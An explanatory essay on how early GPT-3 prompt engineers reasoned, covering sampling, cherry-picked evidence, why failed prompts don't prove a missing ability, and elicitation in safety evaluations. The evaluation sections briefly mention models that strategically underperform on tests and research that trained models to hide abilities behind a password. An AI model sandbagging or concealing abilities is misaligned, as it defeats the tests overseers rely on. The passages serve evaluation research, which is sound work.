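# What early prompt engineers believed about language models, and how those beliefs fared

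## GPT-3 and the people who learned to prompt it

Prompt engineering is the practice of wording a prompt, the text given to a language model, so that the model produces what the user wants. It became a pastime, and then a trade, in the summer of 2020, when the American company OpenAI began to let outsiders use GPT-3, then the largest language model anyone had described. Early users had no manual, so they found out by trial and error which prompts worked and made up explanations as they went. For example, they supposed that a bad prompt could hide an ability the model already had, or that the model wrote about as well as the author the prompt implied. Researchers later tested many of these explanations in controlled experiments. By then, some had already influenced how companies test models for dangerous abilities and train AI assistants.

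### A model that continued text

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. *Out of One, Many* (2022) formally describes such a model as a conditional probability distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). After "Can you come", the word "home" gets a high probability and "bananas" a low one. Changing "come" to "eat" makes "bananas" more likely than "home". To write a paragraph, the software draws one piece from the distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats.

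Before GPT-3, people who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually trained it further on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the model's weights unchanged and put the whole task in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also included solved examples, typically 10 to 100. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Changing the prompt was therefore enough to improve the score, and writing a prompt required no technical skill.

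GPT-3 was a base model with no training to follow instructions, so it treated a question as the opening of a document of unknown kind. Today's chatbots treat a question as something to answer because they are post-trained. Companies take a base model and train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's preferences between responses. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that this second stage changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a separate filter.

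The question "How many eyes does a horse have?" has several fair continuations. In a biology FAQ, the answer comes next. In a children's joke book it is a punchline, and on a school worksheet it is probably another question, such as "How many legs does a spider have?" Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who became the chief chronicler of GPT-3 prompting, used the horse question to argue that if the model starts on a knock-knock joke, the user should rethink the prompt. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, a set of trials by Marcus and Davis, two critics of the model, includes an example of GPT-3 drifting into further questions. One prompt broke off in the middle of a story about a diner with cold soup and no spoon. GPT-3 finished the sentence, added "What do you do?", and went on to ask about a stuck car door, stolen laundry and someone too drunk to drive. Marcus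 and Davis marked this as a failure and called it "random blathering", though it is also a decent imitation of a questionnaire.

Users usually fixed a prompt by making it obvious what kind of document it was. They could put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, and add a few answered examples above if that was not enough. OpenAI (2020) described its service similarly, saying the software would return a completion, "attempting to match the pattern you gave it".

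### Tokens and sampling

GPT-3 worked on tokens, chunks of text from a fixed list of about 50,000. A common word is one token and a rare word splits into several. The splits can be erratic. For example, the number 10 may be a single token, or a "1" followed by a "0". Two words that rhyme may have no token in common, so the model gets very little direct information about spelling or sound. Gwern blamed tokenization for GPT-3's poor rhymes and puns and for some of its bad arithmetic.

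The amount of text GPT-3 could use at once was also measured in tokens. Its context window held 2,048, including both the prompt and the output. Gwern estimated this at 500 to 1,000 words, but by the common rule of thumb of four tokens to three words, it is closer to 1,500 words of plain English prose. GPT-3 had no other memory, so once a story outgrew the window, its beginning no longer affected what followed.

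At each step the software picked one token using the model's probabilities, and users could adjust how it picked, mainly by setting the temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Gwern advised a high temperature for fiction and a low one for questions with a right answer.

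Another setting, "best of", told the software to write several complete continuations and return only the one with the highest total probability. Gwern suggested 20 tries for a hard question with a single answer. For poetry the same setting tended to bring out loops and memorized verse, since both are very probable text. (He never got a new "Jabberwocky" under any settings. Chunks of Lewis Carroll's original always came back.)

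Sampling settings alone could change whether GPT-3 passed a test. In one of Marcus and Davis's prompts, a thirsty person with a cold pours bleach into cranberry juice and drinks it. At temperature 0, GPT-3's continuation put the drinker in the hospital, which counted as a success. At temperature 0.7, the drinker took another gulp and thought it tasted OK, which they scored as flawed. Lin distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples people see. An early user who ran a prompt once at any temperature above zero had seen only one sample.

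### Who could use it

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers. On June 11, 2020, it announced a private beta of an API, which let other people's programs send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the model itself: the service would earn money, few others could afford to run something so large, and the company could cut off people who misused it. For the first two months, the beta was free to customers OpenAI judged qualified, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. By the time it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft that September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications. Marcus and Davis were among the applicants it refused, so an acquaintance with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests.

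People could also use GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton had built the game at a hackathon in his last year of college. In July 2020 his company, Latitude, gave paying players a GPT-3 version called Dragon, as he announced in *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade*. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reported that it cost $10 a month. Players could also write their own opening text, and many did so to use GPT-3 for purposes other than the game. Gwern counted them as early "prompt hackers".

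Findings spread through personal websites, Twitter, LessWrong (a forum about rationality and the risks of AI), the anonymous message board 4chan, and Discord chat servers. Twitter made the model famous. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020) reported that Sharif Shameem, a web developer, got working page layouts from prompts like "a button that looks like a watermelon". It also quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman calling the hype "way too much". The journalist Alex Reisner credits 4chan gamers with inventing, in 2020, the technique that AI companies now market as reasoning.

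### Gwern's page and the idea of tacit knowledge

The fullest record of that summer is Gwern's page on GPT-3 and creative writing. He had spent the previous year training GPT-2 to write poems. After getting access to the API beta in June 2020, he published the verse, parodies, dialogues and puns he made with GPT-3, along with his prompts, settings and extensive advice. He measured progress by how much output he had to discard. He had read 50 to 100 poems from the largest GPT-2 to find one worth keeping, but with GPT-3 and a well-tuned prompt he kept one in five, perhaps one in three. Gwern kept adding to the page for years, and it now discusses GPT-4 and events of 2021, so any given sentence may not reflect what he believed in June 2020.

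He called the new activity "prompt programming", though he thought it was less like ordinary programming than like "tacit knowledge/mechanical sympathy". Mechanical sympathy is a racing driver's term for a feel for the car. He compared prompting to coaching a superintelligent cat that can do the trick perfectly but often just doesn't.

Tacit knowledge is a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed it up in the 1960s by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can balance without being able to state the rule for balancing. The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics laboratories in the 1970s. No team he studied managed to copy a new type of laser from written descriptions alone; those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. If prompting is a skill of this sort, a list of tips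 can teach only part of it. Unlike the laser, a prompt and its settings are easy to copy exactly, but copying them doesn't give someone a sense of what to change when the prompt fails.

Early users' explanations of why a prompt had worked were folk theories. Lin uses the term for intuitive, informal explanations, often incomplete and partly unspoken, that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act toward it. Scholars of social media had earlier applied it to users' guesses about why a feed showed them some posts and hid others. "Folk" describes the kind of explanation, whoever gives it, and Lin observes that researchers hold such theories alongside technical ones. According to Lin, folk theories usually start from something true about the system and go wrong by generalizing it too far.

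Gwern's rule of thumb for failures is a good specimen. When GPT-3 got something wrong, he suspected four things before he suspected the model:

- the context window was too short for the task;
- the prompt was poor;
- the tokens hid what the model needed, such as the letters of a word;
- random sampling had thrown away a good answer.

Some of these explanations are easier to check than others. Users could test the first by counting tokens, and the last by turning the temperature down or looking at the probabilities that the API reported for each token. If the token explanation was right, separating the letters of an anagram with spaces should help, and Gwern found that it did. Matt Brockman, another user, tested thousands of sums and found that accuracy rose several-fold when the numbers had commas, which make them split into tokens more regularly. Gwern conceded that commas might also help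 because people use them when they write out arithmetic. He also predicted that no clever prompt would ever make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, and by his account the many users who tried to prove him wrong failed. A poor prompt is hard to rule out as the explanation, because someone can always suggest another prompt.

### How users made the evidence

Brockman's thousands of sums were unusual. Most of the examples that circulated in 2020 were single outputs that somebody had liked enough to post, often as screenshots. Gwern said that he had curated every completion on his page. Walton, presenting Dragon, admitted that his sample story "may be slightly cherry picked" but insisted that its coherence was typical. A selected example shows that the model produced that text at least once, but not how often it would do so again or whether a plainer prompt would have worked just as well.

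Arram Sabeti, a San Francisco developer and artist, came closer than most to running an experiment. In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, he kept an invented title and author fixed and varied only the line above them. One version described the piece as "an award winning short story", another as just "a short story", and a third read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". He ranked the four versions in advance by the quality he expected, ran each with the same settings until he had five stories, and published all twenty. He wrote that the results matched his expectations, with more polished sentences from the prompts he ranked highest and more spelling and grammatical errors from those he ranked lowest.

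Sabeti made a real comparison, and he volunteered that most of his other GPT-3 posts had been cherry-picked. But he was the only judge, and he knew which prompt had produced which story. He also discarded four outputs that were not stories, such as a copyright notice, without saying which prompts had produced them, though a prompt that often fails to produce a story is surely a worse prompt. Five stories per version of the prompt is also very few when stories from the same prompt differ as much as his do. For example, one of the "plz enjoy" stories, a wry first-person account of an invasion, would fit in the award-winning group.

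Skeptics also selected their examples, but they selected for failures. Marcus and Davis reported 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the items to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, and dropped every item that the game handled well. They kept no record of how many they dropped. GPT-3 through the API still passed 45% of the items that AI Dungeon had failed. Gwern took this as proof that the game was a bad stand-in for the model. Chance must account for some of those passes, because an item that fails once under random sampling may well pass on the next try. However, the game's creator gave other reasons to distrust it.

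On August 2, 2020, Walton (2020) wrote on Twitter that AI Dungeon used GPT-2 to generate the first passage after any custom prompt. Latitude did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API. The company had also trained its model further on text adventures, blocked certain tokens, cut off trailing sentences, and passed along only about the last 1,000 tokens of a session. Walton stressed that the GPT-2 replies were a tiny share of all requests. They hardly affected players, but anyone who typed in a test question and posted the first reply as GPT-3's work was actually posting GPT-2's. One user answered that he was seeing more GPT-3 demonstrations from AI Dungeon than from the official API. Anyone who carried a trick between the game and the API was changing the model, the settings and the amount of text the model received at once, and few of them could have known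 this before that August.

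## Why a failed prompt does not show that a model lacks an ability

Gwern turned his habit of suspecting the prompt before the model into a general rule, which he used as a heading: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". He wrote that it matters whether any prompt works, not whether a given prompt does. Sabeti put it more plainly alongside his *GPT-3* stories, saying that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

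A model can do a task if at least one prompt gets it to, so a single success settles the matter. Proving that it can't would require seeing every possible prompt fail, and nobody can try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made a similar point about software decades earlier, that testing can reveal bugs but can't prove that there are none.

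Gwern compared careless testers to a psychologist who gives an IQ test to a child who dislikes him. The child can easily fail on purpose but is very unlikely to get a high score by accident. Gwern thought anyone who reported a failure should have tried several prompts and settings and looked at where the output went wrong. He suspected that critics instead used the first prompt they thought of and offered the result as proof of what GPT-3 couldn't do.

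### Lower bounds on knowledge

Researchers had reached much the same conclusion before GPT-3 existed. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues studied BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They started from part of LAMA, a test introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni and colleagues, 2019). LAMA turns each fact into a sentence with a blank and checks whether the model's most probable word is correct. The part they used covers 41 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and manufacturers, with one handwritten template for each. They pointed out that a model may have seen a fact in quite different words during training, so its score with any one template is only a lower bound on what it has learned. For example, BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with Intel, but "DirectX is created by" with Microsoft, which is correct.

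To raise the bound, they collected phrasings from Wikipedia sentences that mention both halves of a known fact, and made more by translating templates into German and back. They used a separate set of facts to choose and weight the prompts. Accuracy on LAMA rose from 31.1% with the handwritten templates to 34.1% with the best single prompt for each kind of fact, and to 39.6% with a weighted combination of prompts. Even tiny changes could matter a great deal, as when replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the template for sports positions added 23 percentage points.

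Jiang and colleagues also calculated an "oracle" score of 52.6%, which counts a fact as known if any one of roughly forty prompts produces the right answer. This applies Gwern's criterion literally, but nobody could get that many right answers from BERT in practice, because choosing the prompt that works for each fact requires already knowing the answer. On new questions, a user could get 39.6%. The 2020 dispute over GPT-3 was about much the same difference.

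### The evidence from 2020

Gwern's best evidence came from benchmarks. Word in Context tests whether a system can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 scored below chance on it, while the best systems scored 85%. Gwern reports that better prompting took GPT-3 above 70%. A new wording can't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated sentence pairs, so most of that gain must come from the model. The same reasoning applies to sums, which GPT-3 got right far more often when the numbers had commas, since a comma gives no hint of the total.

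His case against Marcus and Davis is weaker than he made it sound. He wrote that GPT-3 "solved half of them" when Summers-Stay reran the AI Dungeon failures through the API, but those runs covered only about 80 distinct examples, most of them at two settings. More importantly, Summers-Stay gave the same text to a different system, so the retest can't show what better wording would have done.

Marcus and Davis gave an example of that themselves. In MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they described a thirsty person who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They then put the story inside a longer prompt. In it they explained that some actions have serious consequences while others are fine. They ended the prompt with a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, and GPT-3 chose the safe one.

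Besides making the question clearer, the second prompt raises the possibility that the drink is harmless and limits the answer to two options, so a random guess would be right half the time. A fair check would use the same framing for the article's bleach story and see whether the answer changes. The article reports only one run.

Marcus and Davis expected optimists to seize on the success anyway, and replied that there is "no way of knowing in advance" which formulations will work. This is hard to dispute as a point about reliability, since a person who has to know the answer to pick the prompt gains nothing from asking. But they went on to conclude that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more", and unreliable answers don't establish that. A model that had real knowledge, but whose knowledge was patchy or hard to reach, would produce the same mixture of right and wrong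 answers.

The argument resumed in 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander ran six of the published failures through a newer GPT-3. Four answers were right, one was questionable and one was wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who retests only past failures can detect improvement but never deterioration. They ran all 80 examples, and the newer model succeeded on 50%, up from 45% two years before. They graded strictly, failing one answer about eating soup without a spoon only because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. They also found reversals. When asked how many frogs are on a log after six sit on it, two leave and three join, the 2020 model had correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five. Random sampling is bound to produce some changes in both directions, and a tester who reruns only old failures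 will count only the improvements.

### Hidden abilities, lucky hits and smuggled answers

Failed prompts are evidence that a model lacks an ability, though under a strict reading of Gwern's rule they can never prove it, because there is always another prompt to try. The evidence gets stronger as the search gets more thorough. Suppose one sensible prompt in five would bring out an ability if the model had it. Twenty independent prompts would then all fail only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), so twenty failures would be a good reason to doubt the ability. However, the one in five is a guess, and one person's twenty prompts may not be independent, since they tend to resemble each other.

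Gwern himself sometimes treated failed prompts as evidence that a model lacked an ability. When many determined users failed to make GPT-3 rhyme, he took this as support for his theory about tokens. He also tested GPT-3 on parity, which means judging whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. However many solved examples he added, GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probability. That is better evidence than a run of wrong answers, because a model that was starting to learn the task would have given the right answer at least slightly more probability.

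A successful prompt can also mislead. If a model guesses at random each time, someone who tries five prompts on a question with two possible answers has a 97% chance of getting at least one right answer. And a prompt that a person or program has tuned until it works may itself give the model the answer.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen's *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) measured how much this second problem had inflated the scores on LAMA. By then researchers were using software to search for the best prompts, and the prompts it found could be very odd. To ask what position a person held, a tool called AutoPrompt had produced the person's name followed by "explorers voting municipal → consecrated". BERT completed this with "bishop" for every person in the test. Such a prompt scores well if many people on the list were bishops, whatever BERT has learned about any of them.

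Zhong and colleagues built a stronger search method and ran it on a network with random weights. The method still "recovered" some facts, even though the network had never learned anything. They then split LAMA into easy facts, which simple statistical models could predict from the facts used for tuning, and hard facts, which those models could not.

| Prompts | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
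|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten templates | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Best single prompts from Jiang and colleagues | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues' method | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten templates by 27 points on easy facts but by only 2 on hard ones, so most of its advantage probably came from patterns in the tuning data. The newer method gained almost 9 points on the hard facts, so BERT probably already contained some of that knowledge and earlier prompts had failed to retrieve it. However, Zhong and colleagues warn that a better statistical model might predict some of the hard facts from the tuning data too, so a score treated as a lower bound on a model's knowledge can be too high.

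Testers can address these problems by tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting the score on another, as Jiang and colleagues did, and by running the same search on a control that can't have the ability. They can also fix the number of prompts before they start and report every result. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance, a practice that medicine and psychology adopted for similar reasons. Fixing the number of prompts also lets testers replace "it can't" with a more modest claim that another team can check, such as "It failed with fifty prompts by three experienced people".

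Lucky hits can sometimes matter, too. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a guide for AI companies, recommends allowing a model many attempts when that fits the threat, and gives coding as an example. Many attempts help a hacker, who can run twenty programs and keep the one that works, but they don't help a patient who gets twenty conflicting diagnoses.

### Elicitation in safety tests

A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release has to worry about failed prompts more than a benchmark author does, because a user may later find an ability its testers missed. The designer and researcher Andy Matuschak gives chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as an example. He notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper on it appeared 19 months after the one on GPT-3, and takes this as a sign that reliable testing before release may be impossible.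 Safety researchers call drawing out a model's best performance elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got and what somebody else could get.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published example guidelines for closing that gap. Testers first give the model basic training in following instructions, along with good tools and software that lets it work through long tasks. They practice on a set of development tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. They sort the failures into three kinds and treat each differently:

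- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work almost anywhere. Examples are a refusal on ethical grounds, or a bug that cuts off the instructions. Testers fix these even during the final test, or simply count the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers try to cure them on the development tasks but leave the ones that turn up in the final test.
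- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of its token allowance. Testers can patch these during the test, or work on them beforehand and then let them stand.

A model's refusal to answer does not show that it lacks the ability. METR aims to estimate what the model could do if someone removed the refusals, which takes only a little extra training.

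The guidelines also answer the complaint that a search for better prompts never has to end. Testers may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and either all major causes of failure or the five biggest. They also check for luck. Warning signs include scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated runs of a ten-point task, or a much better result on the development tasks than on the test. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to. METR called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by these rules.

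In a companion report, METR (2024) measured the gap by testing versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a mixed set of fairly easy tasks that required a model to act with tools. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's additions, which included reworded prompts, better tools and more computation per task, had a smaller effect. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites METR for the claim that elicitation makes a much larger difference than the model version, but in METR's report the two are comparable. Most of the measured gain came from further training, which a prompt writer could not have supplied.

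More recent evidence is mixed. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, it could not put a confident upper limit on their abilities in the time it had, partly because small changes to the surrounding software helped a lot and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. But a commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* said that the 2025 model Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, with only a command line, compared with 74% for a fuller setup. Companies now train models directly on tasks of this kind, so there may be less untapped ability for a tester to find, though this reasoning applies much better to tasks with checkable answers than to messy ones.

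The UK government's AI Security Institute follows a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test answers from leaking into the tuning, fix glaring failures and report negative results as well as positive ones. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. It also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and leaves the more intuitive parts, which are close to what Gwern meant by tacit knowledge, to a working group.

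Company rules tend to be looser. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promises in its safety framework to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities" whenever a first round of tests can't rule out a dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this 50% on its criterion for elicitation, because the company never showed that its efforts would match those of a likely attacker. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation on models that pose systemic risks and to match what realistic misusers could manage.

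Outsiders can judge a test only if they know how hard the testers tried. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for companies to disclose how they ran their dangerous-capability tests. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a company should publish its result as a lower bound on the model's ability, together with the test conditions. It also argues that a company planning to release a model's weights publicly should do its elicitation first, since it will have no control over the model afterward. The paper adds that models can strategically underperform on tests, a complication Gwern anticipated with his IQ test.

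Evaluators may well have arrived at all this without Gwern. METR says it based its guidelines on its own experience of testing models, and the idea of a lower bound had already appeared in work by Jiang and colleagues, which Gwern's page cites. The influence of later discoveries about prompting is easier to document. *The Elicitation Game* says it was motivated by people repeatedly drawing unsuspected abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Its researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested how well various techniques could bring it out. They knew the models had the ability because they had hidden it themselves, whereas nobody in 2020 could say for certain whether GPT-3 had the ability in dispute.

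## Whether examples in a prompt teach a task or identify it

Adding solved examples was one of the most reliable ways to improve a GPT-3 prompt, but people disagreed about why it worked. Some thought the model learned the task from the examples. Others thought it could already do the task, and the examples only showed which task the user wanted. If the second explanation is right, a clear description might work as well as examples.

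The title of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", suggests that examples teach the model a task. Brown and colleagues called the model's adaptation to a prompt "in-context learning", but they wrote that GPT-3 might be learning new tasks from the prompt or recognizing old ones, and that this could vary by task. They thought it probably learned to unscramble words from the prompt, whereas its ability to translate must have come from training.

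### The French translation test

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that examples mostly point the model to something it has already learned, which they called "task location". They drew on the prompt experiments that Gwern, Sabeti and players of AI Dungeon had posted online. Their main argument was that ten pairs of translated sentences contain only a tiny part of the vocabulary and grammar of French, so a model that translates well after seeing them must have already learned French. They therefore tested whether the model needed the examples at all.

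They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures the proportions of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in a machine's translation that also appear in a human's. The score is the geometric mean of the four proportions, reduced if the machine's version is too short and multiplied by 100. If the human wrote "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine wrote "the cat sat on a mat", the machine's version would match on 5 of 6 single words, 3 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 1 of 3 runs of four, for a score of about 54. BLEU heavily penalizes harmless differences, so a score in the thirties can represent quite good translation.

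Reynolds and McDonell compared OpenAI's prompt format with a bare one on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models. The bare format put "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" on the next line for the model to complete.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI format, no example | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI format, one example | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
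| Bare format, no example | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Bare format, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Bare format, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |

On Curie, the bare format with no example beat OpenAI's format with ten by more than 5 points. A prompt about a "masterful French translator" did almost as well as the bare format, at 32.9. More informatively, ten examples added 9.2 points to OpenAI's format but only 0.1 to the bare one, which is what we would expect if the examples mainly clarified what the user wanted. The failures also fit this explanation. With OpenAI's format and no example, the model often wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores like the blanks on a worksheet, instead of attempting a translation.

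OpenAI's own results point the same way. Just one example raised the full-size GPT-3's French-to-English score from 21.2 to 33.7, and nobody could learn French from one sentence pair. (OpenAI scored these translations with different software, so the figures aren't comparable with the table.)

Oddly, Curie's score fell from 33.3 to 27.6 when it got one example in the bare format. After examining the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the model had treated the example as part of a continuing story, and that the example's content had leaked into the next translation, an effect they called semantic contamination. Ten unrelated sentences make it much clearer that each pair stands alone. In OpenAI's format, a single example helped, presumably because that prompt was so unclear that the gain from identifying the task outweighed any contamination.

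This table is limited evidence. It covers one task, which Reynolds and McDonell chose because they were short of time and money. They say that simple format changes also improved most of OpenAI's worst zero-shot prompts, but they give no scores for those. The main result is reversed on Babbage, where OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 25.1 and the bare format with none scored 23.5. OpenAI had also published a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for the model Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie, which is higher than any score in the table. They couldn't repeat that test because of API limits, and their rerun of OpenAI's one-example prompt scored 7 points below the published figure, so something other than the prompt had changed too.

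Reynolds and McDonell may also have compared Curie with the wrong model. OpenAI had not announced the sizes of its API models, and they assumed 13 billion parameters for Curie and 6.7 billion for Babbage. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, ran the API models on standard tests and found that Curie scored close to the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Babbage close to the 1.3-billion-parameter version. In *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a user of OpenAI's forum quoted a company list that also gives 6.7 billion for Curie. If Curie is that size, the right published score for comparison is 36.4, which is still 3 points above Curie's best. The table therefore shows that OpenAI's zero-shot score greatly understated what Curie could do, but it doesn't rule out that many examples help in some other way.

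### Identifying a task as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea of task location a mathematical form. Their example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although the prompt could also have continued with her profession. They supposed that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. A model that predicts text well has to work out the concept from the words so far, and it does the same with a prompt:

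p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

- p(output | prompt) is the probability that the model gives to a particular continuation, such as "Polish".
- p(output | concept, prompt) is the probability of that continuation if a particular concept lies behind the prompt. For "name, then nationality", the probability of "Polish" is high.
- p(concept | prompt) is the probability of that concept in light of the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common the concept was in training, multiplied by how well it predicts the prompt.
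- The integral adds up the results over all possible concepts, each weighted by its probability.

Examples have their effect through the third of these terms. Suppose only two concepts are possible, "name, then nationality" and "name, then profession", and they start out equally likely. If each example is four times as probable under the first, three examples make the odds 4³, or 64 to 1, in its favor. More generally, n examples multiply the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one by exp(n·r), where r is the average logarithm of the ratio of an example's probability under the wrong concept to its probability under the right one. Here r is ln(1/4), or about −1.39. As long as r is negative, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially as examples are added, and the model ends up predicting from the right one without any change to its parameters.

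The mathematics is harder for real prompts, because a list of examples is unlike ordinary text. A biography of Einstein almost never jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model still finds the right concept if each example adds more evidence about it than the unnatural joins between examples remove. Longer examples therefore help, even when only the question is longer.

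The researchers tested the theory on small networks trained on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The networks failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. In some settings accuracy fell with the first few examples and then recovered, much as Curie's did. The researchers suggested that the unfamiliar structure of the prompt was distracting at first, whereas Reynolds and McDonell's explanation was that content leaked from the examples.

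Nobody knows what the "concepts" of a large model are, or how many it has, so this is better evidence that task location could work than that GPT-3 worked this way. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a direct objection, from research that tested whether language models satisfy the martingale property. A Bayesian learner has this property when the order of its data doesn't matter, meaning that seeing more data of the kind it predicts should not, on average, change its prediction. The language models violated the property, and the researchers concluded that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian. The formula may still be a useful approximation, but it probably doesn't literally describe how the models learn.

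### Wrong labels

If a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt, wrong answers in those examples should make it perform much worse. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to the full GPT-3, and usually gave 16 examples. In one condition, they replaced the correct label of every example with a random one, so a positive movie review might be labeled "negative".

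Mislabeled examples lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models still did better with mislabeled examples than with none. Replacing the examples' texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 when the model had to predict the label directly. The models apparently used the examples to identify the kind of text and the allowed answers, and relied on their training for the rest.

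This strongly supports task location, but random labels are a weak test. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the examples cancel each other out instead of teaching the wrong rule. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, the classification score of one model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, fell by nearly 10 points.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues at Google (2023) tested whether a model follows its training or its examples when the two disagree. They reversed all the labels in the examples but graded the answers by the true labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its usual score, while one that follows them falls below 50% on a question with two answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3 with further training, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Google's largest PaLM model, with 540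 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%. Both models were clearly using the pairing of texts and labels that Min and colleagues had found to matter so little.

The original GPT-3 models never fell clearly below chance, even with every label reversed. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but their argument is circular because they count the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a "small" model on the grounds that it behaves like one. The PaLM results are better evidence, since those models had the same training data and differed only in size. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversed labels also usually hurt performance significantly in two later families of open models, LLaMA and Falcon.

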